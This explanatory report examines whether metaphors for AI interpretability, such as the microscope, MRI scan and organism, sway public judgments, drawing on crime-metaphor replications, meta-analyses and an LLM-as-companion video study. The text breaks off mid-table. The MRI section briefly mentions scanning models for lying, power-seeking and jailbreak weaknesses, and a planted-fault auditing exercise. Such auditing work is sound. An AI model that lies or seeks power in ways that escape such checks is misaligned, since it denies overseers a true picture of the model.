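# Experimental evidence on how metaphors for AI shape public and policymaker judgments

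## What the "seeing inside" metaphors claim and how an experiment can test them

People explain artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it to familiar things, such as a tool, an agent, a companion, a brain or a black box. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems call their instruments microscopes and scanners. Psychologists, communication researchers and computer scientists run experiments to test whether such descriptions change what people believe about AI, how well they think they understand it, how they use it and which rules they want for it. They usually run framing experiments, which randomly assign people to different descriptions of the same thing and compare their later judgments.

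"Seeing inside" metaphors present interpretability research, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, as direct observation of a system's interior. They compare it to looking through a microscope, taking an MRI scan or studying the biology of an organism. These metaphors are relevant to how much people trust evidence that an AI system is safe, and their possible effect on readers depends on how far they depart from what researchers can observe.

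### Why a trained network is hard to understand

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier layers and passes on a result. How it combines them depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of these. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a huge body of examples, and nobody chooses the individual values. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, software first cuts the user's words into chunks called tokens and turns these into numbers. As Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains, the numbers then pass through the layers, the last layer produces one new token, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

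Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A delivery app accepts a tip because someone programmed it to, but he concedes that nobody can say precisely why a language model picks one word over another. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that developers set the conditions, as a gardener does with water and a trellis, but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

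A developer can read every number in the network, but researchers do not yet know what the numbers mean. Because everything is visible, Thomas Fel, who studies image-recognition models, prefers "glass box" to "black box" in the Harvard Gazette interview *‘A beautiful puzzle’*.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by identifying the internal components and computations that produce it. Studying neurons one at a time often fails because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse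 autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a much larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match something a person can name. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more.

Researchers now dispute whether the second network is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he labels a working hypothesis, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023, and he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.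 The two figures count somewhat different things, so their ratio overstates the gain. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. If Cammarata is right, "looking inside" is closer to a literal description than it was in 2025, when the three best-known metaphors appeared in print.

### The microscope

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published on March 27, 2025, summarizes two technical papers for general readers. Anthropic wrote that it was trying to build "a kind of AI microscope" because talking to a model teaches only so much, and added, "So we look inside." A reader who knows microscopes from school may infer that researchers see the model's workings directly and completely, at least in the part they examine.

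In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku indirectly, by training a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the original neurons and roughly reproduce their activity. For a single prompt, they then computed an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to one another and to the answer. They pruned the graph and grouped related features by hand. Activity that the replacement failed to reproduce appears in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them.

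So the researchers examine a substitute and check their findings on the original. When they gave Haiku an unfinished sentence that called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for a Texas step on this prompt, but it doesn't show that the graph is complete. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

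In the post that introduces the microscope, Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools, and that a person needs a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from those successes.

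Some of this caution did not reach the public. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, which covered the papers on their release, compared the tool to brain imaging and said it let researchers see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active at any step. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that its graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

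### The MRI scan

The scan metaphor, unlike the microscope metaphor, suggests a doctor who finds the disease. Amodei wants "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI", a checkup with a high probability of detecting tendencies to lie, a drive for power, weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and much else. Developers would treat the problem and scan again, as a doctor does. A reader may infer that the instrument already exists and that a clean scan means nothing is wrong with the model.

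Amodei claims neither. He calls the checkup a long-run aspiration and says he "would bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years. The test he could point to in 2025 was an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, some with help from interpretability tools, but this is little evidence of how often a scan would find a fault that nobody had planted. He also concludes that "AI MRI" is so undeveloped that it makes no sense to require it by law, which the metaphor alone would hardly suggest to lawmakers.

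*Model Medicine* (2026) has since used the comparison to name a piece of software, "Neural MRI" (Model Resonance Imaging), which arranges existing interpretability techniques as scan modes named after hospital ones. In a hospital, a T1 image shows anatomy through differences in how tissues respond to a magnetic field. The T1 mode of Neural MRI displays a model's architecture, and the T2 mode displays "weight health", judged from the distribution of the weights. The software produces a report under the radiologist's headings Findings, Impression and Recommendation. Using this diagnostic format does not show that the diagnoses are correct.

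The technical link between brain imaging and interpretability research is statistical. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review from July 2026, notes that researchers developed representational similarity analysis for recordings of human brain activity and later applied it to artificial networks. It also treats the linear probe, a simple classifier that checks whether a layer's activity carries a given piece of information, as essentially the same method as one that neuroscientists use on brain scans. According to the review, current explanations typically cover a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

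### The organism

Lindsey and colleagues open their paper with a comparison to biology. They say that a simple training algorithm produces intricate mechanisms, much as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate creatures, and they liken features to cells. Readers may infer that the parts in the diagrams are natural units that existed before anyone looked, and therefore that the diagrams faithfully describe how the model computes. Some may go further and think of the system as alive.

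"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" cautions that the analogy between features and cells "shouldn't be taken too literally", since biologists know what a cell is and the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". It calls its case studies existence proofs and acknowledges that the tools biased which cases were chosen. Features for a planned rhyme word, its most quoted finding, turned up in only about half of the poems examined. Its strongest warning is that a safety investigation using the method has a "very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that matters, so a search that finds no problem should only modestly lower anyone's estimate of the danger.

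The biological comparison was still in use in 2026. In January Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* quoted Josh Batson, the paper's corresponding author, who called the work "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike math or physics. The article also compared the research to doctors' use of MRI. In October Dean Ball imagined a near-perfect "brain scan" running constantly on deployed models in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, but conceded that the field is very far from that. Writers mix the three metaphors, and Lindsey and colleagues use the microscope in the paper with "biology" in its title. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a published article which comparison influenced its readers.

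### How a framing experiment works

A survey that asked people where they had read about interpretability and what they thought of it would struggle to show whether the articles had influenced them, because readers of enthusiastic articles may have been enthusiasts already. A framing experiment randomly assigns each participant to a text. Each group then has roughly the same proportions of enthusiasts, skeptics and engineers, so a later difference between the groups comes from either the texts or chance.

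The comparison needs a control text that describes the same research without the metaphor. *NLP Meets the World*, a 2025 paper of advice for language researchers who talk to journalists, recommends replacing a mental term with a non-mental one where possible, and otherwise explaining what a word such as "predict" or "reason" means in the context. A literal version of the microscope story might read: "Researchers trained a second model that approximates the first and used it to estimate which internal signals contributed to an answer." But this version includes the fact that the method is approximate, which "researchers built a microscope for AI" leaves out. If the two groups' judgments then differed, the extra fact could be the cause instead of the metaphor. Both texts have to contain the same facts, and they should match in length, tone and difficulty.

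After reading, participants answer a comprehension question about content that all versions share, and then answer identically worded questions about the judgments being studied. Researchers often exclude people who fail the comprehension question, which is reasonable if they do so sparingly. But if the literal text is duller and more of its readers fail, only the most careful readers remain in that group, and the groups' members no longer differ only by chance.

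Those judgments are of five kinds, and a description can change one and leave the others where they were.

| Outcome | What researchers record | Example for the MRI metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the system | What a person takes to be true of the AI or of the research | "Can researchers tell when a model is lying?" |
| Perceived understanding | How well a person says they understand something | A rating from 1 to 7 of "I understand how researchers examine a model" |
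| Measured understanding | How well a person does on a test of that understanding | Sorting faults into those the method could find and those it would miss |
| Reliance | Whether a person follows the system's output, usually as agreement between their final answer and the system's | Answering a question, seeing the AI's answer, and keeping or changing one's own |
| Policy judgment | A stated preference or an action concerning rules, funding or oversight | "Should the law require a scan before release?" |

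Perceived and measured understanding can differ because people tend to rate their understanding of a mechanism higher before trying to explain it than after, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. Measures of reliance also need to account for whether the system is right, since following it when it is wrong is harmful. The effect of beliefs on policy views is the least predictable. Someone convinced that scans work might want to make them compulsory, or might decide that good scans allow other rules to be lighter. These two reactions could cancel out in a group average, and a researcher who asked only about policy would then find no effect.

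### How to read the results

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people read a microscope text and 100 a literal one, and that 60 of the first group and 50 of the second want a law requiring interpretability tests. A significance test assumes that the wording made no difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more in either direction. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.16 here. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not. With 400 people in each group and the same percentages, the p-value drops to about 0.004. Because the calculation assumes that the wording has no effect, the p-value cannot be the probability that this is true, though it is often misread that way.

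A Bayes factor is a ratio that measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, here an effect against no effect. Unlike a p-value, it can support the claim that there is no effect. The researcher has to state beforehand what sizes of effect the first hypothesis predicts, and the result depends on that choice. If the hypothesis predicts gaps spread around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, the study with 100 people per group gives a Bayes factor of about 1.1, so the data fit both hypotheses almost equally well. The larger study gives about 12 in favor of an effect. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the smaller study would instead favor no effect by about 1.7 to 1, because a gap of ten points is small compared with the gaps predicted.

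A null result, one that shows no detectable difference between conditions, may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. A p-value above 0.05 does not show which is the case. If the microscope text raised support from 50% to 60%, a study with 100 people per group would miss the effect about seven times in ten, and one with 400 per group about one time in five. If support were exactly 50% in both groups, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect would be only 1.7 with 100 people per group and 3 with 400. Even in the larger study, the 95% confidence interval would include differences of up to about seven points in either direction.

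## Crime as a beast or a virus: the standard metaphor experiment and its replications

In the standard experiment on metaphor and policy, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, told some readers that crime was a "beast" and others that it was a "virus", then asked what a city should do about it. Other researchers repeated the experiment with mixed results. Researchers then argued about what to compare a metaphor with, how to classify people's answers and how many people to ask. The same problems will arise in any test of the microscope or MRI metaphor.

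### Conceptual metaphor theory

The experiment tests an idea from *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. English speakers talk about "digesting" information and call a book "meaty". Lakoff and Johnson argued that such phrases reflect a habit of understanding something abstract (ideas) in terms of something concrete (food). They called the underlying comparison a conceptual metaphor. In their account, people carry inferences from the concrete domain, the source, to the abstract one, the target.

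*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) uses the economy to illustrate how a metaphor draws attention to some features of its subject and hides others. People who think of economic trouble as weather, as in "economic storm", should conclude that nobody can control it, while those who think of it as a disease, as in "debt virus", should conclude that politicians can cure it.

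*Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*, a 2021 study, presents a strong form of the theory, in which metaphors determine how people think and act. A framing experiment can only test a weaker prediction, that two groups who read the same facts under different metaphors should reach different conclusions. Each group's conclusions should also lean toward what people would do about the thing the metaphor names, such as a beast or a virus.

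### One word in a crime report

Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people to imagine a real wild beast preying on a city or a real virus infecting one, and to say what they would do about it. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. If the theory is right, people who read about crime described as a beast should favor police and prisons, and those who read about it as a virus should favor work on causes such as poverty and poor schooling.

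In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. One version described crime as a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" its neighborhoods, and the other as a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighborhoods. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the proposals into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties, new jails) and reform (a search for root causes, a better economy, better schools). Answers that gave equal weight to both counted half toward each. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers in the beast group and 56% in the virus group (p < 0.001).

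The second experiment reduced the metaphor to a single noun in the opening sentence, "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", with "virus" in the other version. The participants, like most of those in the later experiments, came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small amounts for short tasks. Enforcement made up 71% of the answers in the beast version and 54% in the virus version. Many people had simply asked for more police, so the researchers also asked what a police officer's role in Addison was, and moved an answer to reform if the person thought of officers mainly as a deterrent or as role models. Enforcement then made up 59% of the beast answers and 37% of the virus answers, a wider gap. The clarification was sensible, but it also shows how much the size of the effect depends on the way researchers interpret the answers.

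The word "beast" might make people think of hunting and cages whatever the topic. To test this, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 235 people for a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then had them read the report without a metaphor. The two groups proposed enforcement about equally often (64% and 65%). In another pair of experiments, people chose whether to investigate schools, the economy, the police or the prisons before making a recommendation. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40% of beast readers and 22% of virus readers chose the police or the prisons. When it was in the last sentence, the figures were 31% and 36%, a null result.

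The researchers concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what comes after it. For example, in the Addison report the city's "defense systems have weakened", which fits an animal attack as well as an infection. In both cases the difference between the experiment that found an effect and the one that did not was significant at the 0.05 level. But none of these experiments analyzed data from more than about 250 people, so the explanation rests on small samples.

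Because people usually judge policies by comparing proposals rather than writing down the first remedy they think of, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave participants a list of remedies in random order: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better schooling with after-school programs, and welfare with new jobs. In two of the three experiments, the list also included neighborhood watch programs with community outreach. Across Experiments 2 to 4, with 939 participants, 42% of those who read about crime as a beast put an enforcement remedy first, compared with 31% of those who read about it as a virus. The gap was similar in each experiment, at 10, 13 and 11 points.

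Overall preference for enforcement was 19% in Experiment 2, 76% in Experiment 3 and 39% in Experiment 4. The researchers attribute part of the variation to the neighborhood watch option, which they counted as enforcement, and part to more conservative participants in the later experiments. But Experiments 3 and 4 offered the same five remedies and differed mainly in how people ranked them on the screen, so the question format apparently changed answers more than the metaphor did.

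Thibodeau and Boroditsky call the influence covert. In Experiment 2, only 3% of participants pointed to the metaphor when asked which part of the report had influenced them most. In the earlier studies, participants usually pointed to the statistics. In Experiments 3 and 4, just under half could fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". Participants chose a remedy that matched the metaphor 54% of the time if they remembered it and 56% of the time if they had forgotten it. This shows that a metaphor can affect people who don't remember it, but it doesn't show that they failed to notice it while reading.

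In 2011 the researchers found that the metaphors shifted support for enforcement by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by about 8. The 2013 data complicate this comparison because the metaphor moved Democrats by 12 points, Independents by 13, and Republicans by 3 in the opposite direction. The 2013 sample included only 155 Republicans, too few to establish the difference without adding the 2011 data. The researchers suspect that people with a settled party view on crime resist a metaphor for it.

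### "Crime is a problem"

If people who read the beast version support enforcement more than people who read the virus version, the beast may have raised support, the virus may have lowered it, or both. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a third version that opened without a metaphor ("Crime is a problem"). They also doubted that the original manipulation was confined to one word, because the report goes on to describe a city that was "in good shape" and then "succumbed". So they wrote a second set of texts without these supporting metaphors, in which the city had been "secure" and crime had "increased". This gave six versions, with each of the three openings appearing with and without the supporting metaphors.

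In Steen and colleagues' first two experiments, participants ranked five remedies both before and after reading. Each person's score, from 0 to 2, was the number of enforcement remedies among their top two choices. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among 253 Dutch participants, who read about the real city of Almere, and from 0.75 to 1.15 among 259 Americans, who read about Addison. The metaphors made no detectable difference to the increase, which was about the same whichever text people had read.

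The researchers infer that reading about crime makes people want more enforcement, but their design cannot quite show this. They asked participants about the country's ten largest cities before the text and about one city with a crime wave after it. This change of question could account for some of the rise in support for enforcement, and nobody ranked the remedies twice without reading the report in between.

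Answering the question in advance might also have fixed people's opinions before they read the metaphor. The third experiment, with 252 people, dropped the advance question and again found no effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that their first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but only a 27% or 28% chance of detecting a small one. They ran a fourth with 1,026 people, enough by their calculation to detect a small effect. The average score was 1.10 for "problem", 1.05 for "beast" and 1.09 for "virus". When they counted only first choices, as in the 2013 analysis, 56% of "problem" readers, 53% of "beast" readers and 55% of "virus" readers chose enforcement.

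### An answer option that changed sides

Both teams had counted neighborhood watch programs as enforcement because of a survey in the 2013 paper, in which 35 people rated each remedy from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement). Patrols and prison sentences scored above 85, while neighborhood watches scored 59, slightly above the midpoint.

For *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated the survey in 2014 with 242 people. The other four remedies scored about the same as before, but neighborhood watches had dropped 22 points to 37, on the reform side. The same people, when asked to match remedies to metaphors, assigned neighborhood watches to the virus more often than to the beast. The first survey was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop (p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that the economic crisis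 and then the disputes over race and policing in 2013 and 2014 changed how Americans thought about crime policy.

The change matters because neighborhood watches were the most popular first choice in the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues. If participants understood them as reform, Steen and colleagues had counted some virus readers as evidence against the theory when their choices fit it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the 350 people from that experiment who had read "beast" or "virus" in the original text with 526 from a new experiment of their own. When neighborhood watches were counted as enforcement, virus readers appeared to want more enforcement than beast readers, the reverse of what the theory predicts. When they were counted as reform, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a significant effect in the predicted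 direction (p = 0.041).

That p-value comes from a model that also included sex, age, party and other variables, which an automatic procedure selected from a longer list. A plain comparison of 34.0% with 29.6% gives a p-value of about 0.16. The model also allowed the effect to differ by sex, and in its estimates almost all of the effect was among women. This is weak support for a general effect of metaphor on the preference for enforcement.

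The uncoded choices are better evidence that the wording had an effect. Across all five remedies, the two groups' choices differed significantly (p = 0.003). Neighborhood watches were the only remedy with a clear difference, chosen by 32% of virus readers and 20% of beast readers. The next largest difference went against the theory, since 24% of beast readers and 18% of virus readers chose welfare and jobs, a reform remedy. That difference was not significant after correction for five comparisons. Whether these data support the theory therefore depends mostly on how participants understood the neighborhood watch option.

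To avoid the ambiguous option, Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran a second experiment in which 521 people chose between patrols and schooling. Among those who read that crime was a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read that it was a virus. The reported p-value of 0.039 is for a test of whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08. In these data, the metaphors shifted opinion by 5 to 7 points, while Republicans and other participants differed by 10 to 20 points. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 claim that metaphor matters more than party did not hold up in their later work.

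The German replication had a different coding problem. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) repeated the first experiment from 2011, which used longer metaphors and open answers. Half of the participants read a simile (crime is "like a virus") instead of a metaphor, which made no difference. Of the 115 people in the analysis, mostly students, 30 proposed as many reform measures as enforcement measures. The original rule split such answers between the two categories, but Christmann and Göhring left them out because there were so many that splitting them would have blurred the comparison.

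Among the remaining 85 people, 19 of 44 beast readers (43%) and 10 of 41 virus readers (24%) proposed enforcement. The p-value was 0.034 in a one-tailed test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction, and would be 0.068 in the usual two-tailed test. Under the original rule for mixed answers, the difference was not significant at all. Christmann and Göhring call this a successful replication, but it would be fairer to call the result inconclusive, though in the expected direction.

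Their reasons for choosing a small sample were also mistaken. They assumed a medium-sized effect, larger than the one in the original experiment, and warned that a very large sample can make coincidental differences significant. If the wording makes no difference, chance produces a significant result in about 5% of studies, whatever their size. A large sample can make real differences significant even when they are too small to matter, but researchers can address this by reporting the size of the difference.

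### Neutral wording and prior opinions

Thibodeau and Boroditsky dispute that "problem" is a neutral control. They asked 248 people to rate the opening sentences from 0 to 100. "Problem" made crime sound less severe (58) than "beast" (80) or "virus" (78). "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors in severity (81), but people found it a much more common way to talk about crime. If people who read "beast" and people who read "problem" answered differently, the cause could therefore be severity or familiarity rather than metaphor. If they answered alike, that would not show that the virus metaphor caused the difference between the virus and beast groups, because no independent evidence establishes what a neutral answer would be.

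This is a good objection if the aim is to isolate how metaphor works in the mind. For practical purposes, though, a journalist or press office wants to know whether readers will judge differently if the article uses the metaphor instead of the sentence that would otherwise be there. To test that, the control has to be a realistic alternative, but it need not be neutral. A literal account of interpretability research might be duller than "a microscope for AI", and the writer would want to know the effect of that difference too.

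The two teams also disagree about whether to measure opinions before participants read the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky consider this unnecessary, since random assignment already makes the groups comparable. They also think it can distort the results, because people like to be consistent with what they have just said, or guess that the researcher wants them to change their minds.

But the advance answers in the first two experiments by Steen and colleagues show that people's existing preferences leave little room for a single word to change their choices. The odds of choosing enforcement after reading were about 7 times higher in the Dutch experiment, and 14 times higher in the American one, for people who had put it first beforehand than for those who had not. (The odds are the share who choose something divided by the share who do not.) In the 2013 experiments, the odds of choosing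 enforcement were only about 1.6 times higher for beast readers than for virus readers. Researchers can also use the advance answers to account for these differences between people, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Asking the advance question some weeks earlier would reduce the risk of influencing the later answers.

Metaphors may also have an unusually small effect on judgments about crime. Steen and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a metaphor influences readers only if they need it to understand the text, and most adults understand crime well enough without one. Christmann and Göhring report that in another of their studies, on the refugee crisis and other German controversies, metaphors affected only people who knew little about the subject. If the hypothesis is right, a metaphor for interpretability research, which few readers know anything about, could have a larger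 effect than a metaphor for crime, though the crime experiments cannot confirm this.

### What the pooled studies show

Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis combined the results of 91 experiments on political topics from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants, and gave more weight to the more precise experiments. It included only experiments that compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one, so the four experiments by Steen and colleagues qualified but the 2011 beast and virus experiments did not.

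They expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They counted an effect as positive if opinions moved in the direction the metaphor implied. The pooled effect was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). For a yes-or-no question to which about a third of people say yes, this is a gap of about five percentage points.

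The average combines two kinds of experiment. In 55 experiments the metaphor was in the words, as when a report on the euro crisis described countries as "under fire" and "losing ground". Their pooled effect was 0.04, or about two percentage points. In the other 36 the metaphor was in the concept, whether or not the text contained any figurative words. For example, a news story that focuses on who is ahead in the polls presents an election as a race even if it never uses the word. The effect in these experiments was 0.22, about five times as large.

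Brugman and colleagues classified a frame as metaphorical by its name, such as "game" or "strategy". An article that reports poll standings contains different information from one that reports the candidates' policies, so readers may be responding to the information and not to any comparison with a game. The difference in effect therefore doesn't show that conceptual metaphors are five times as powerful as metaphorical wording. The experiments on wording come closer to testing metaphor alone, and the effect in them is very small. On science and education topics, the effect of metaphorical concepts was only 0.11, half the effect on other topics.

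Metaphorical wording also had a larger effect on beliefs, such as how threatening something is (0.27), than on attitudes, such as which policy people prefer (0.03). The estimate for beliefs is based on 16 studies and is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.48. Still, the results suggest that a metaphor can change people's beliefs without much effect on their policy preferences. Brugman and colleagues found no significant effect on what people intended to do, and none of the 91 studies measured actual political behavior.

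The true effects may be smaller still because of publication bias. Journals prefer significant results, and a small study gets one only if its effect is large, so this bias makes small published studies show bigger effects than large ones. Brugman and colleagues found this pattern with two standard tests. A third method, which estimates how many studies are missing from a lopsided set of results, estimated that only one was missing and left the pooled effect at 0.11. The average effect was 0.13 in journal experiments and 0.05 in those from dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Brugman and colleagues saw no sign that researchers had kept trying analyses until one gave a significant result, and they conclude that publication bias may have influenced their results somewhat.

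Two other meta-analyses, by Sopory and Dillard (2002) and Van Stee (2018), covered metaphor and persuasion on a wider range of topics. Both concluded that metaphorical messages are more persuasive than literal ones. The studies in Sopory and Dillard's analysis date from 1983 to 2000, before the period that Brugman and colleagues examined, and dealt only with metaphorical wording.

### How many people a test needs

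The probability that a study detects an effect of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares the researcher expects in the two groups. The value 1.96 comes from the significance threshold of 0.05, and 0.84 comes from the power of 80%. With the 2013 result, p₁ is 0.42 and p₂ is 0.31. The squared sum is 7.84, the bracket is 0.4575 and the squared gap is 0.0121, so n is 296, or roughly 300 people per group.

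If the true gap were half as large, 5.5 points around the same midpoint, the bracket would hardly change, but the squared gap would fall to a quarter of its size. The required n would therefore roughly quadruple, to about 1,200. The table applies the formula to the gaps researchers have reported.

| Gap in support | Where it comes from | Needed per group | Actual number per group |
|---|---|---|---|
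| 18 points | Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, first experiment | about 110 | about 230 |
| 11 points | Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013, Experiments 2 to 4 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 4.4 points | Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, pooled data with new coding | about 1,750 | about 440 |
| About 2 points | Brugman and colleagues, metaphorical wording | about 9,800 | 55 separate studies, averaging 366 people in total |

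In the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues, about 350 people read the beast metaphor and 350 read the virus metaphor, ignoring differences in the supporting metaphors. The experiment had about an 86% chance of detecting an 11-point gap, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap half that size. It is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the one in 2013, provided its coding was right, but poor evidence against a smaller one. Thibodeau and Boroditsky object that only half of those people read the original text. With that half alone, the chance of detecting an 11-point gap drops to about 58%.

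A significant result from a study that is too small is also misleading. If the true gap is five points and each group has 260 people, as in the 2015 experiments, the observed gap has to be about eight points to be significant, so every significant result overstates the effect. A researcher who plans the next study around the published gap will recruit too few people. A researcher who expected half the 2013 gap and wanted to compare two metaphors with a literal text would need about 3,600 participants, three and a half times as many as the largest beast and virus experiment had.

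## Language models presented as machines, tools or companions

In the crime experiments, researchers varied a word or a few sentences and asked about policy. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, varied a whole video lesson about large language models and asked what viewers believed about the models. In a follow-up, they also recorded whether viewers went along with a chatbot's answers. The videos changed beliefs more than behavior, and they also made people more confident.

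### Dennett's stances as three videos

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting what a complex system does. Someone playing against a chess program could, in principle, work out its next move from the electrical states of its chips (the physical stance). She could ignore the chips and assume that the program does what its makers designed it to do (the design stance). Or she could treat it as an opponent that knows the rules and wants to win (the intentional stance), which is by far the easiest way to predict a chess move. A person can use all three stances on the same program, since they aren't rival claims about what it really is.

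Chen and colleagues made a video of less than five minutes for each stance. In the machine video, which represents the physical stance, the narrator explains that a language model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Viewers try to finish the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." and learn that a mechanism called attention picks up clues from the earlier words. The model then chooses among the most probable next words, such as "beach" or "mountains".

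The tool video, which represents the design stance, covers uses such as summarizing text and practicing for interviews. It also gives tips, such as asking about the top tourist attractions in Paris instead of just typing "tell me about Paris". In the companion video, which represents the intentional stance, the narrator compares using a model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you" and ends by calling language models "social and intelligent beings".

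The videos have the same narrator, a similar introduction and a similar passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text, but they differ in much more than metaphor. Each contains facts or claims that the others lack, and the companion video shows a robot figure where the others show a box labeled "LLM". The videos therefore resemble the conceptual frames in Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis, where a new frame often came with new information.

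The videos also match Dennett's stances only loosely. Next-word prediction describes an algorithm, not circuits. A chess player can take the intentional stance toward a program without believing that it cares about anyone, whereas the companion video's narrator says that the model is like a friend who cares. The companion group's results are therefore evidence about a strong claim of friendship, not about the intentional stance in general.

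### What viewers came to believe

In November 2024 Chen and colleagues recruited 489 American adults through Prolific, a paid-study website, and kept 470 after removing those who had rushed or not paid attention. They admitted only people with no computing background who rated their own knowledge of AI as basic at best. Almost all (94%) had at least a bachelor's degree, so the sample is closer to educated laypeople than to the general public. The researchers randomly assigned 116 people to the machine video, 119 to the tool video, 117 to the companion video and 118 to no video.

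Everyone then rated how capable current language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and getting hungry, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Ratings like these measure what psychologists call mind perception, the mental states that people attribute to something, whether or not it has them. Such ratings tend to fall into a few clusters. An influential 2007 study proposed two, agency (such as self-control and memory) and experience (such as hunger and pain), and later researchers proposed three.

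The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups together. The difference came from ratings of cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), while ratings of physiological capacities hardly differed (1.14 against 1.12). The overall averages weight the three categories equally, so the physiological ratings make the gap look smaller than the half point found in the other two. Still, few people concluded that language models have feelings, and emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale even after five minutes of material presenting language models as caring friends.

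Chen and colleagues had already published results from the same 470 people in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025). They had decided before collecting the data to sort mental capacities into body, heart and mind, following a 2017 study.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | No video | Machine | Tool | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 3.37 |
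| Body | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
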